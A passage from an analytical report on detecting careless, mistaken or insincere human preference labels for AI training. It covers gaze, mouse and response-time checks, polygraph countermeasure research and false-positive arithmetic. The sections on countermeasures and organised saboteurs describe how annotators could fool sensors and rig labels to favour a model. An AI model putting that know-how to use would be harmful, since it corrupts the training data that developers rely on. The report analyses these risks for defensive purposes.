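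For those last two groups, the developer could instead look for people who show no response to the deliberate swaps. One missing response would mean little because single readings are unreliable, but a consistent lack of response over dozens of swaps might indicate that an annotator seldom forms a view. The developer could also count how often each annotator objects to the swaps, which requires no eye tracker.

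Instead of measuring pupils, a developer could ask annotators on the same screen, "Is this the answer you meant to choose?" Suppose that 200 of 10,000 clicks are slips, and that pupil readings correctly classify 65.5% of the slips and 65.5% of the other clicks, as the first Tübingen experiment would suggest. The test would flag 131 slips and 3,381 correct clicks, so fewer than 4% of the flagged labels would be slips. Someone would then have to check the flagged labels, most simply by asking the annotator. The developer could have asked about all 10,000 clicks from the start, and each answer can take less than the five seconds for which the Tübingen researchers recorded the pupil.

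Asking should also recover many of the errors that people notice but don't report. Tübingen participants kept quiet because they blamed the computer or their own fingers, or thought the wrong picture was part of the task. A direct question with a button for changing the answer removes most of those reasons. In the first experiment, people reported or later identified 92% of the swaps, well above what the pupil threshold achieved, although some of the later identifications may have been guesses.

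Asking annotators to confirm their choices will not catch every error. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still accepted outcomes they had not chosen, even after being told to look out for false ones. Annotators who see the same question hundreds of times may also start to click "yes" automatically. Showing both answers again would make the check harder to pass without thinking, because annotators could compare the answers instead of relying on memory. For a sample of pairs, the developer could also ask annotators to choose again a few days later, with the answers in a different order. This would also reveal some cases in which the annotator had not formed a preference.

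Where annotators already confirm their choices, pupil measurements would be worth adding only if they found errors the annotators had missed. A developer could test this by secretly swapping some of the annotators' choices during ordinary labelling work, asking them to confirm every choice, and checking whether their pupils respond more strongly to swaps they wrongly confirm than to their genuine choices.

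## Gaze and mouse tracking as a check for careless labelling

Asking annotators to confirm their choices does little about those who never read the answers, because they can confirm without reading. But this carelessness is easier to detect than lying, because eye movements show whether someone looked at the text. If an annotator never looked at answer B, they cannot have based their label on comparing it with answer A, whatever they felt or wanted.

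Eye tracking can also reveal things people don't report. In *I know what you’re going to ask me* (2019), an eye-tracking study of surveys, some respondents spent as little as 32% of the time needed to read the material, and their accounts of the survey did not match what they had done.

### Predicting preferences from reading

Chang and colleagues recorded crowd workers judging AI answers on their own computers for a dataset called IFLLM. Each worker picked Wikipedia topics to learn about, then asked chatbots at least three questions over at least 90 seconds. In the comparison tasks, workers saw answers from two models side by side and chose one before asking the next question. A program called WebGazer estimated gaze from the webcam image, and the website logged the answer and character at the gaze and mouse positions.

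The researchers converted these logs into features, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest character reached, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict the choice. It was 64% accurate, against 55% for text alone. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the labels they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

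Mouse data contributed more than gaze data to the classifier's accuracy, which fell from 64% to 61% without the mouse and to 63% without gaze. The design favoured the mouse, though, because the instructions encouraged workers to move the pointer to wherever they were looking, and they had to scroll through long answers. For short answers, the classifier relied much more on gaze.

The classifier worked partly because people tend to finish reading the answer they like. This complicates any filter for carelessness, since uneven reading is normal even when the choice is honest. An annotator who sees an obvious error in the first line of answer B may stop there and correctly choose A.

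Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model scored the results out of 10. Training on the workers' labels raised the average score by 0.11, compared with 0.12 for the text-only model's predictions and 0.35 for predictions from text and mouse data. The predictions from text and mouse data were therefore better training material than the labels they were supposed to predict, as one would expect if mouse movements helped to show which labels to trust.

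The comparison with the workers' labels is not quite fair, because the predictions came with confidence values that the training method could use, and the labels had none. But the text-only predictions had confidence values too and did no better than the labels, so the mouse data probably helped. Adding gaze to the mouse data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the classifier had learned from noise in the webcam recordings.

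### Reward models with simulated gaze

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added predicted gaze to reward models without tracking any annotators. They used two existing programs, trained on recordings of people reading other material, to predict how readers' eyes would move over a text, such as how long they would spend on each word. They then trained a reward model on public datasets of human ratings, giving it these predictions alongside the text. On one dataset, accuracy rose from about 66% to 68–72%, depending on the language model and the method. On another, it rose from about 54% to 56–62%.

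This gaze is synthetic, so it contains no information about the person who gave the label. The program would produce identical gaze values for a careful annotator and a careless one, even if they gave opposite labels to the same pair. The improvement may come from what the programs had learned about reading in general. The version with gaze also had slightly more parameters than the version without it.

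Simulated gaze could still help a filter by estimating how long a pair should take to read, which a developer could compare with the annotator's actual reading time. The programs that simulate gaze would first have to work well on chatbot answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were trained on fairly small datasets that did not match the task.

### Screening workers by where they looked

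Chang and colleagues also used gaze to decide whose data to keep, a rare example of such a filter in use. On average, at least 75% of a worker's gaze readings had to fall inside the answer boxes, and the worker's gaze had to get at least 30% of the way through the answers. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one of these thresholds. The researchers then checked workers' short summaries of each conversation for weak or non-committal ones, and removed 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks.

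The difference between 39 and 24 may not equal the number of false alarms. If all 24 were among the 39, as the description suggests, the reviewers cleared 15 of the flagged workers, or 38%. But some cleared workers may have been careless, since someone can write a passable summary from general knowledge or after skimming one answer, and some removed workers may have read everything but disliked writing. If the reviewers knew who had been flagged, they may also have read those summaries more suspiciously. The filter's sensitivity is unknown because the figures don't include how many of the 44 workers who passed both thresholds were careless.

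The gaze thresholds alone would have removed 47% of the workers, but the researchers removed 29%, which shows that they did not trust the thresholds enough to use them alone.

The removed workers had completed only five or six tasks on average, while those who stayed had completed more than 20. Careless people may give up sooner, but an average over five tasks is also less stable than one over 20, so a single bad session could push an attentive newcomer below the threshold. Averages can also hide carelessness, since a worker who reads closely for 40 tasks and clicks blindly through 10 could easily pass, and the developer would keep all 10 bad labels.

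Some of the flagged workers may have had poor cameras. WebGazer learns to estimate gaze while the user looks at and clicks buttons around the screen. Chang and colleagues accepted anyone whose calibration accuracy reached 70%, to balance data quality against the number of workers they could include. They enlarged the text and, for some measures, counted each glance at an answer as lasting a full second, but they do not report how accurate the gaze estimates were during reading. If an attentive worker looked at the answers 90% of the time and the webcam placed a fifth of those readings outside the boxes, the measured share would be 72%, and the worker would fail. Webcam tracking is more likely to be accurate enough to show whether someone looked at the left or right answer than to show which sentence they read.

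### Fast readers and readers who miss the point

Even a precise eye tracker cannot measure understanding. *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension?* (Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar, 2022) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 21 university staff and students as they completed a travel survey. The survey contained two attention checks, which were questions that respondents were instructed to leave blank. Everyone passed the short one, but six people failed the long one, a 105-word paragraph that had the instruction at the end and would take an average reader about 21 seconds to read.

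Reading time did not separate the two groups. Those who failed looked at the paragraph for 23 seconds on average, and those who passed for 22. One person passed after seven seconds, and another failed after 60. The one who failed said he had read the instruction twice while thinking about his last holiday.

The recordings of eye movements were no better a guide. Four of the six people who failed had read the paragraph thoroughly, compared with only five of the 15 who passed. A filter that required thorough reading would have flagged 10 of the 15 people who passed and two of the six who failed. The sample is tiny, and the paragraph was unusual because only its last sentence mattered. But some pairs of AI answers can also be judged on one line. If two answers differ only in the final result of a calculation, an expert can check that line and ignore the rest.

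Babakhani and colleagues think the four thorough readers misunderstood the paragraph, and the participants' comments support this. One had taken it for background theory. An annotator who misunderstands an answer can mislabel it without being careless. However, someone whose eyes keep moving while their mind is elsewhere could produce much the same recording. The length of each pause might offer a clue, since the eyes of those who failed rested for 277 milliseconds at a time, compared with 226 for those who passed. That difference would be hard to measure with a webcam system that records gaze every 100 milliseconds, like the one used in IFLLM.

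### Response times, mouse movements and attention checks

Developers don't need a camera to record how long each label takes. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) compared response times with attention checks in experiments that controlled who was careless. Participants completed a personality questionnaire carefully, carelessly throughout, or carelessly for the last third. Some attention checks were absurd statements, such as "I have never brushed my teeth", and others told respondents which option to pick. The table gives the AUC of each method in the four experiments that worked as planned.

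| Participants | Attention checks | Careless throughout: time | Careless throughout: checks | Careless for last third: time | Careless for last third: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | 3 absurd statements | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Conscripts | 3 absurd statements | 0.85 | 0.83 | No better than chance | 0.62 |
| Online workers | 8 absurd statements | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
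| Online workers | 8 instructions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Average response time was good at identifying people who were careless throughout, but poor at identifying those who became careless towards the end. Goldammer and colleagues suggest that times for individual questions might work better than an average. Their instructions also made careless participants easier to detect by telling them to finish as quickly as possible. A real careless annotator might instead be slow, for example because they are watching television while they work. A minimum time per task, like the 90 seconds in IFLLM, would also make careless workers harder to distinguish from careful ones.

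Attention checks are not a perfect standard either. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites evidence that some people answer such questions wrongly even after reading them aloud. In the Goldammer experiments, the consistency of people's answers to similar questions was a better indicator of partial carelessness than response time, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.86. The nearest equivalent in preference labelling is to show an annotator the same pair twice.

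A developer could time each label separately to look for the moment when an annotator stops reading. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) discusses this approach for surveys and warns that a sudden increase in speed may only mean that the questions have become shorter. Dividing the time by the number of words in the two answers would correct for length but not for difficulty, and an annotator can label an easy pair carefully in a few seconds.

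Mouse movements have a similar problem, because they can reflect a hard question as well as carelessness. Pokropek, Żółtak and Muszyński (2023) found in *Mouse Chase* that some cursor measures responded to their experimental conditions as strongly as standard measures of carelessness did. But in *Predicting respondent difficulty in web surveys* (2020), cursor movements helped to predict whether someone had received the easy or hard version of a question, more accurately than response time alone. A developer who flags unusual movements could therefore discard honest labels on hard pairs. Adjusting for each person's usual mouse behaviour improved the predictions in the 2020 study, so a filter would probably need the same adjustment. It could also compare each annotator with others who judged the same pair.

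### Predicting wrong labels from ordinary work records

Most of these studies measured carelessness or predicted the annotator's choice. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) instead predicted whether labels were wrong. It used 42,611 tasks from Apple in which 751 annotators had rated search results for music, video and apps, and experts had checked the ratings. The model combined time on task, each annotator's past error rate and experience, and features of the task such as how popular the search was. It used no cameras or mouse tracking. Its AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for video and apps.

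A developer can use this as a baseline for judging gaze tracking. An annotator's past performance was among the strongest predictors, and a company that audits its annotators already has that information. But search ratings follow detailed guidelines, so the same model might do worse on open-ended preferences, where an annotator's past errors are harder to define.

Peters and colleagues used the scores to choose which labels experts should check first. About 10% of labels were wrong overall, but among the 100 music labels with the highest scores, the rate was more than four times as high. To find 80% of the errors in music labels, the experts would have had to check about 3,000 labels instead of 5,000. Peters and colleagues recommend shuffling the selected labels, because experts who know that the most suspicious ones come first may judge them too harshly.

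A developer could use gaze in the same way. If an annotator's eyes never seemed to reach one of the answers, the system could show the pair again and ask the annotator to read both. If the annotator had already read both, the repeat would take an extra minute of work, but the developer would not lose a good label.

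## How well people can defeat physiological tests

An annotator who loses pay whenever a sensor flags a label has a reason to learn how to avoid flags. Polygraph researchers have found that countermeasures, which are deliberate acts meant to change a test's result, can weaken many physiological tests, usually without making them useless. But their participants were mostly volunteers with little to gain, and most took the test only once.

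### Altering the comparison

People may be able to defeat a physiological test even though few can stop their palms from sweating at will. Polygraph tests compare responses, so a guilty person can pass a concealed information test by responding more strongly to the neutral items. Suppose the true item produces a response of 10 units and each of four neutral items produces 4, a gap of 6. If the person raises two of the neutral responses to 10, the neutral average becomes 7 and the gap shrinks to 3.

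Suppressing the telltale response is harder. The National Research Council noted a widespread belief that countermeasures cannot do this in polygraph tests, but it found no published research on the question. Brain responses may be an exception. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) describes two papers in which people voluntarily weakened the P300 brain response to items about something they had experienced. A change to the task might prevent this, and suppression may not work for facts as familiar as a person's own name.

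A filter for preference labels would have the same weakness if it compared each physiological response with the annotator's usual one. Anything that made the usual response stronger or more erratic would make insincere labels stand out less. Annotators would also have an advantage over people taking a polygraph test, because they already know which of their labels are insincere, whereas people taking a polygraph must work out which questions the examiner will compare.

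### Skin conductance and breathing

The main evidence that training works against the polygraph comes from Charles Honts and colleagues. In mock-crime experiments, they briefly trained guilty participants in physical countermeasures, sometimes combined with mental ones, and the polygraph then caught substantially fewer of them. This happened with both comparison question tests and concealed information tests. Honts defends the polygraph, so hostility to the test is unlikely to explain the results. Still, the Council wanted other laboratories to confirm them. In 2003 it concluded that there is "reason for concern" about countermeasures, particularly from people with strong incentives and ample resources. It found no open research on people who were both highly motivated and extensively trained.

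According to Ben-Shakhar, mental countermeasures may be the most harmful kind because an examiner cannot see them. In two studies of concealed information tests, they significantly weakened detection by skin conductance but had no effect on a measure of breathing. Some other studies, however, found little or no effect on detection by skin conductance.

In *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, Elaad and Zvi (2019) let people choose when to use a countermeasure. They asked 161 students to play a murderer hiding six details of the crime, and offered two extra course credits for passing the polygraph. They told 120 of the students that false answers about neutral items might confuse the machine, but warned that nobody had tested the method. On average, these students gave false answers about 14 of the 48 neutral items.

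Students who used countermeasures had skin conductance and pulse responses to the true items about a third weaker than those of the other 41 students, while breathing hardly differed. But the AUC for skin conductance was 0.78 with countermeasures and 0.81 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few students in the comparison group, the experiment could have missed a drop of 0.1. The students using countermeasures also gave their false answers aloud so that the researchers could count them, so any examiner would have noticed.

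Breathing withstood countermeasures in the studies, so adding a breathing sensor could give some protection. But those countermeasures were aimed mainly at other signals, and people can also control their breathing directly. When nobody used countermeasures, breathing was the weakest of the three measures, with an AUC of 0.68.

### Brain and gaze measures

Countermeasures can defeat the original P300 test, which measures a brain response. Experiments showed this within a few years of 1998, when David Lykken argued that brain responses were too fast to manipulate. In response, Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory at Northwestern University developed the complex trial protocol, in which people first press a button to confirm that they have seen an item and then do a separate task. *The P300-based, complex trial protocol for concealed information detection* (2012) reports that in earlier tests this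 design detected 90–100% of people using countermeasures, with fewer than 10% false positives. The countermeasures also tended to delay the button press, which revealed who was using them.

The laboratory then found a countermeasure that removed the delay. Murphy and Rissman report that the brain signal still detected more than 80% of people trained to use this countermeasure, compared with more than 90% in tests without countermeasures. The 80% figure appears to come from a very small experiment in *A novel countermeasure against the reaction time index of countermeasure use* (Sokolovsky, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2011). Participants tried to hide that they recognised their own birthday. They read written instructions, repeated them in their own words and received $10 an hour, with no bonus for beating the test.

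The test detected 11 of the 13 people who used the new countermeasure (85%). Of the 12 people who used none, it detected 11 (92%) according to the paper's abstract, but 10 (83%) according to the results section. The apparent drop in accuracy could therefore come from a single person, or there may have been no drop. The loss of the delay is better established. Sokolovsky and colleagues say that neither they nor the reviewers of their earlier papers had thought of this countermeasure, so a filter that withstands every known countermeasure may still fail against a new one.

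In a different design, the screen tells people after each answer whether the test has judged them truthful, and the analyst also measures their brain response to this verdict. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested this design in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*. They recruited 90 people and had 60 of them steal a ring in a mock theft. Without countermeasures, the thieves' P300, a brain response linked to recognition, was 6.1 microvolts larger for the ring than for other jewellery. Mental countermeasures reduced the gap to 2.7 microvolts. The response to the verdict still separated thieves who used countermeasures from innocent people, with an AUC of 0.86. However, these thieves had practised only against the recognition response, and the verdicts on the jewellery were random, so participants could not learn from them which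 countermeasures worked.

These results also depend on averaging. Sokolovsky and colleagues showed each date 75 times and kept about 50 recordings per date, whereas an annotator usually judges a pair once. Countermeasures can also defeat more expensive equipment. Ben-Shakhar cites a functional MRI study in which they reduced detection accuracy from 100% to 33%.

Eye movements are partly voluntary, and in one comparison countermeasures affected them more than they affected skin conductance, heart rate or breathing. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn to control them. Participants had five seconds to memorise four faces, and in half of the trials one of the faces was a celebrity's. People tended to look at the celebrity first and then avoid that face, even when the researchers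 asked them to hide their recognition and gave them simple advice on how to do it.

In a second experiment, 15 people saw a graph of their own eye movements after 32 trials. Over the next 32 trials, the pattern disappeared from the group's average, but it remained in a group that had seen only a graph of other people's results. Personal feedback had a clear effect even though participants received only course credit and no reward for succeeding.

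A classifier could still distinguish the famous faces from the unknown ones, with an average AUC of at least 0.96 in every group. But the researchers had trained it on some of each person's own trials, including trials after the feedback, with the famous faces marked. A developer could not mark a dishonest annotator's data in this way, because the developer would not know which preference labels were insincere.

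### Whether examiners notice

Polygraph examiners often reply that countermeasures tend to fail and that they can spot people who try them. Reasonable evidence supports the first claim for people who have had no training. The Council cites experiments in which trying countermeasures made innocent people look more deceptive, and most of the few studies of sedatives and other drugs found little effect. The simple advice in the experiment by Delmas and colleagues did not help either.

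The second claim has much weaker support. One early study by Honts and colleagues suggested that examiners could detect countermeasures, but examiners did poorly in several later studies. Motion sensors may reveal some physical countermeasures, but the Council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones. However, most countermeasure experiments used researchers or their assistants as examiners, and experienced professionals might do better. The Council knew of no study in which examiners made a systematic effort to detect and deter countermeasures. Examiners' own experience cannot show how well they detect countermeasures, because they seldom learn about the ones they miss.

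Japanese police examiners watch for frequent movements, sighs and sniffing, and tell the person to stop. According to Matsuda and colleagues, they also record several signals, including breathing, partly because mental countermeasures don't seem to affect breathing. Some of these precautions require an examiner in the room, but many annotators work from home.

Even a reliable method of detecting countermeasures would not show which labels are bad. Many innocent participants in the experiments by Honts and colleagues said they had tried to influence the result. Honest annotators might do the same if they fear losing pay to a false alarm, and a developer who treated countermeasures as proof of dishonesty would wrongly penalise them.

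### What annotators could learn from rejected labels

Participants in these four experiments attended one session, typically of less than an hour, whereas an annotator may judge thousands of pairs over several months. If the developer tells annotators which labels it rejected, each rejection gives them some information about how the filter works. This feedback is less informative than a graph of a person's own eye movements, but annotators would receive far more of it.

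Suppose a filter normally rejects 40% of an annotator's insincere labels, and a countermeasure reduces this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the annotator would need to try about 80 insincere labels with the countermeasure and 80 without. Someone who falsified one label in ten would have to submit 1,600 labels, perhaps a week's work or more. Twenty people who pooled their results would need to submit only 80 labels each and could finish in a day.

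The developer could slow this learning by paying for flagged labels as usual and not revealing which ones it had flagged. Annotators would then get feedback from the developer only through rarer events, such as losing access to a project. But they could still practise with their own equipment, and they might discover the general method from job advertisements, consent forms or the sensors themselves.

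### Careless workers and organised saboteurs

Careless workers mostly want to save time, so they have little reason to fake a signal unless faking it takes less effort than reading the answers. Learning to influence skin conductance or an EEG recording probably takes more effort than reading. Gaze and time on the page are easier to control, and a trick that worked could spread quickly among workers who talk to each other. The developer might then see gaze records that suggest more careful reading, even though the labels are no better.

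An organised saboteur, such as a company that secretly pays annotators to favour its model, has much more reason to prepare. The Council expected foreign intelligence services to look for ways to help their agents pass polygraph tests. A company could similarly buy the developer's type of sensor and let its annotators practise for weeks while watching their own signals. Defeating the test would be harder if the developer kept the scoring rule secret and changed it from time to time.

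Saboteurs can also avoid detection without controlling their physiological responses. A company could recruit people who sincerely prefer its model's style, leaving a test for insincerity with nothing to detect. Annotators who work from home also control the recording equipment, and the developer may not be able to distinguish tampering from a poor webcam or a loose electrode. Rejecting every label that comes with an unclear recording would lose honest labels from people with cheap equipment, but accepting those labels would let saboteurs avoid the test by producing bad recordings.

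### Deterrence

A test can deter misconduct without detecting it, as long as people believe it works. The Council thought polygraph screening probably has some value of this kind, because it may discourage violations and encourage people to admit them, whatever its accuracy. The fake lie detector that prompted students to confess could not detect lies at all. Annotators wearing sensors might likewise read more carefully or hesitate to favour a model. Deterrence would affect only careless and insincere labels, though, because fear of being caught doesn't stop people from making mistakes they are unaware of.

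The effect could fade faster among annotators than among people who take a polygraph test once every few years. At the 10% false-positive rate in the earlier example, the test would flag about 20 good labels a day from an honest annotator who judged 200 pairs. It would also accept many of a careless annotator's blind clicks. If the developer reported the flags, both annotators would soon have good reason to doubt the test. Keeping the flags secret might preserve the belief for longer, but annotators may also stop fearing a test that never seems to have consequences.

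The test might also become less accurate if annotators stopped believing in it. The Council found mixed support for the idea that a convincing card demonstration makes the polygraph more accurate. It also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. A developer who trusted the sensors too much might similarly cut back on expert audits.

A trial with dummy headsets could measure how much wearing one deters careless labeling, but it would have to run for months, because better labels in the first week would not show whether annotators stayed careful once they had seen what the system failed to flag.

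## How many flags would be false: base rates and thresholds

Even if no annotator tried to beat a physiological test, most of its flags could be wrong. The number of false alarms depends on the number of good labels as well as the test's accuracy. When bad labels are rare, a test that wrongly flags a modest share of good labels can flag far more good labels than bad ones.

### From error rates to predictive value

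Suppose a developer tests N labels, of which a share b is bad, using a test with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. The test flags N × b × s bad labels and N × (1 − b) × f good ones. Dividing the first number by their sum gives the earlier formula for positive predictive value. N cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how many labels are tested.

Dividing the wrong flags by the right ones gives a simpler expression, which the National Research Council calls the false positive index:

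false alarms per bad label caught = (f / s) × (1 − b) / b

The factor f / s depends on the test, and (1 − b) / b depends on the labels. The second factor is 1 when half of the labels are bad, 9 when 10% are, and 99 when 1% are. The Council describes a test with an AUC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars. Someone who fails it has an 81% chance of being a liar if half of the people tested are lying, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is.

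Even professionals commit the prosecutor's fallacy described earlier. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen observed in 1955 that their colleagues tended to equate a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated this for security screening by imagining 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an AUC of 0.90, higher than it expected from the polygraph.

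| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Flagged employees who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

In the Council's terms, a "suspicious" threshold catches most spies and a "friendly" threshold flags few people. With the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. A test that flagged nobody would classify about 99.9% correctly, so the overall percentage of correct results is almost useless for judging a test for something rare.

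Passing the test is also weak evidence of innocence. With the friendly threshold, 0.08% of the employees who pass are spies, compared with 0.1% of all employees. Yet the Council found that many polygraph and counterintelligence officials believe passing clears a person of suspicion. A developer who treated unflagged labels as verified would make the same error.

A low rate of flags can show that a test misses most of its targets. In one US Defense Department programme, about 3% of 8,784 examinations produced a significant response or substantive information. The Council calculates that a test flagging 3% of people, nearly all of them innocent, catches 48% of serious violators if its AUC is 0.90 and 25% if its AUC is 0.80.

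### The same sum for 100,000 labels

An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so turning it into error rates requires a model of how the scores are distributed. The National Research Council used the simplest common one, in which the scores of truthful and deceptive people follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains that a larger d′ means the two groups are easier to tell apart.

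The three-step calculation for labels starts from an AUC of 0.86, the median in laboratory polygraph studies, and a threshold that catches 80% of bad labels.

1. The AUC is the chance that a random bad label scores above a random good one. The difference between two such scores has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so AUC = Φ(d′ / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.86 gives a d′ of 1.528.
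2. To catch 80% of the bad labels, the threshold must lie 0.842 standard deviations below their average. That puts it 1.528 − 0.842 = 0.686 above the average of the good labels.
3. About 24.6% of a bell curve lies more than 0.686 standard deviations above its centre, so the false-positive rate is 24.6%.

With an AUC of 0.60, d′ is 0.358. The threshold then falls 0.483 standard deviations below the average of the good labels, so the test flags 68.6% of them. The table applies these rates to 100,000 labels.

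| AUC | Bad labels | Bad labels caught | Good labels flagged | Flags that are right | Bad share after dropping flagged labels | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1% | 800 | 24,400 | 3% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.86 | 25% | 20,000 | 18,500 | 52% | 8% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 25% | 20,000 | 51,400 | 28% | 17.5% | 71% |

The base rates are illustrative. The 1% might represent deliberate dishonesty, and the 25% might represent bad labels of every kind on a difficult task. At the 25% base rate, with an AUC of 0.60, 28% of flags are correct, barely more than the 25% from flagging labels at random.

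The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the 2003 review, provides a check on these formulas. For a 1% base rate and 80% sensitivity, it lists 21 false alarms per hit at an AUC of 0.90 and 45 at 0.80, which match the formulas' results. At 0.60 it lists 73, while the formulas give 85. The Council warns that such numbers "should not be taken literally" because real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width, but it does not expect a different credible model to change their order of magnitude.

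A developer could also choose a stricter threshold that catches only 20% of bad labels. At an AUC of 0.86, the false-positive rate then falls to 0.9%. If 25% of labels are bad, 88% of flags are correct, but dropping the flagged labels lowers the bad share only to 21%. If 1% of 100,000 labels are bad, the test catches 200 bad labels and flags about 880 good ones, so more than four-fifths of the flags are false.

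### Accuracy on lies and accuracy on mistakes

The most favourable row of the table, in which 52% of flags are right, wrongly combines an AUC of 0.86 with a 25% rate of bad labels. The AUC comes from studies of people who knew they were lying or hiding something. If a quarter of an annotation team's labels are bad, most of the bad ones are probably careless, mistaken or based on unformed preferences, and polygraph research gives no accuracy figure for those.

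Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 25,000 bad labels are insincere and the other 24,000 are honest mistakes that produce the same bodily responses as good labels. The test would catch 800 of the insincere labels. It would also flag 24.6% of the mistakes, about 5,900, and 24.6% of the 75,000 good labels, about 18,500. About 27% of the flagged labels would be bad, and dropping them all would remove a quarter of the data but reduce the share of bad labels only from 25% to 24.4%.

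The Council notes a related problem in screening, where examinees may believe they are lying when their answer is true, or believe they are telling the truth when it is false. Similarly, an annotator who picks the right answer but thinks it is wrong could set off a lie detector.

For honest errors, an AUC nearer 0.60 is easier to defend, because Zhu and colleagues' decoders did poorly on hallucinations that readers had missed. This is still a rough guess, and sensors might do better on labels from people who never read the answers.

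### Scoring annotators over many labels

A developer could judge an annotator by the average of their readings across many labels. Averaging reduces random error but not error shared by all of a person's readings, such as that caused by a naturally strong sweat response.

The correlation r between the errors in one person's readings measures how much of the error is shared in this way. If each reading has a variance of 1, the average of n readings has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The gap between good and bad annotators stays the same while the spread shrinks, so the separation becomes:

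d′ for n labels = d′ for one label × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

*Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) gives a more general version for teams judging the same event. As n grows, the square root approaches √(1/r), so with r = 0.2 the separation cannot exceed 2.24 times its starting value. The table starts from an AUC of 0.60 for a single label.

| Labels per annotator | AUC if r = 0 | AUC if r = 0.05 | AUC if r = 0.2 |
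|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

If r is 0.2, almost all the benefit comes from the first hundred labels. At an AUC of 0.71, a test that caught 80% of dishonest annotators would also flag about 52% of honest ones. Among 1,000 annotators, including 20 saboteurs, it would flag 16 saboteurs and about 506 honest annotators.

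Even this is optimistic, because it compares an annotator whose labels are all bad with one whose labels are all good. If one annotator labels badly 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, the gap between their averages is only 40% as large. With r = 0.2, the AUC for telling them apart would level off at about 0.59. So a few hundred labels would separate two such annotators, as estimated earlier, only if each annotator's readings share very little error.

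Nobody seems to have measured r for preference labels, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* measured people's responses to painful heat on two days. The reliability between days was 0.77 for skin conductance and 0.34 for pupil size, where 1 would mean that the differences between people were exactly the same on both days. *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* found excellent reliability for pupil measurements but only fair reliability for skin conductance. A day's score usually averages many readings, so r for single readings would be lower than these figures. But stable personal differences clearly exist, so an r of zero is unlikely.

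Panels of AI judges show the same ceiling. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges compare pairs of answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number to 5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. These results concern different judges, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated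 readings of one annotator.

One way to raise the ceiling is to add a source with different errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to six of the most capable ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made few of the same mistakes. A developer might gain more from adding reading time to skin conductance than from collecting another thousand skin conductance readings.

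The other way is to measure the shared error and subtract it. Sorkin's formula has a second term that keeps growing with the number of readings if some are more informative than others and the analyst knows which. The analyst can then estimate the shared error from the less informative readings. For an annotator, the developer could take readings on easy pairs that the person has clearly labelled correctly and subtract their average from the other readings. Subtracting the average reading across all the annotator's labels would not work as well, because it would remove the difference the developer is looking for if the person always labels badly. Even with the easy-pair average subtracted, an annotator who responds strongly to hard pairs but not to easy ones would still look suspicious.

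### Dropping, down-weighting, flipping and rechecking

The developer also has to decide what to do with flagged labels. The table gives the share of bad labels that would remain after each option, with the test that catches 80% of them. It assumes that a second annotator rechecks each flagged label, makes independent errors and is right 90% of the time, and that the developer always adopts the second verdict.

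| Treatment of flagged labels | AUC 0.86, 1% bad | AUC 0.86, 25% bad | AUC 0.60, 25% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.3%, keeping 75% of the data | 8%, keeping 62% | 17.5%, keeping 29% |
| Halve their weight | 0.7%, keeping 87% of the total weight | 19%, keeping 81% | 23%, keeping 64% |
| Flip | 25% | 23% | 56% |
| Recheck | 2.7% | 9% | 12% |

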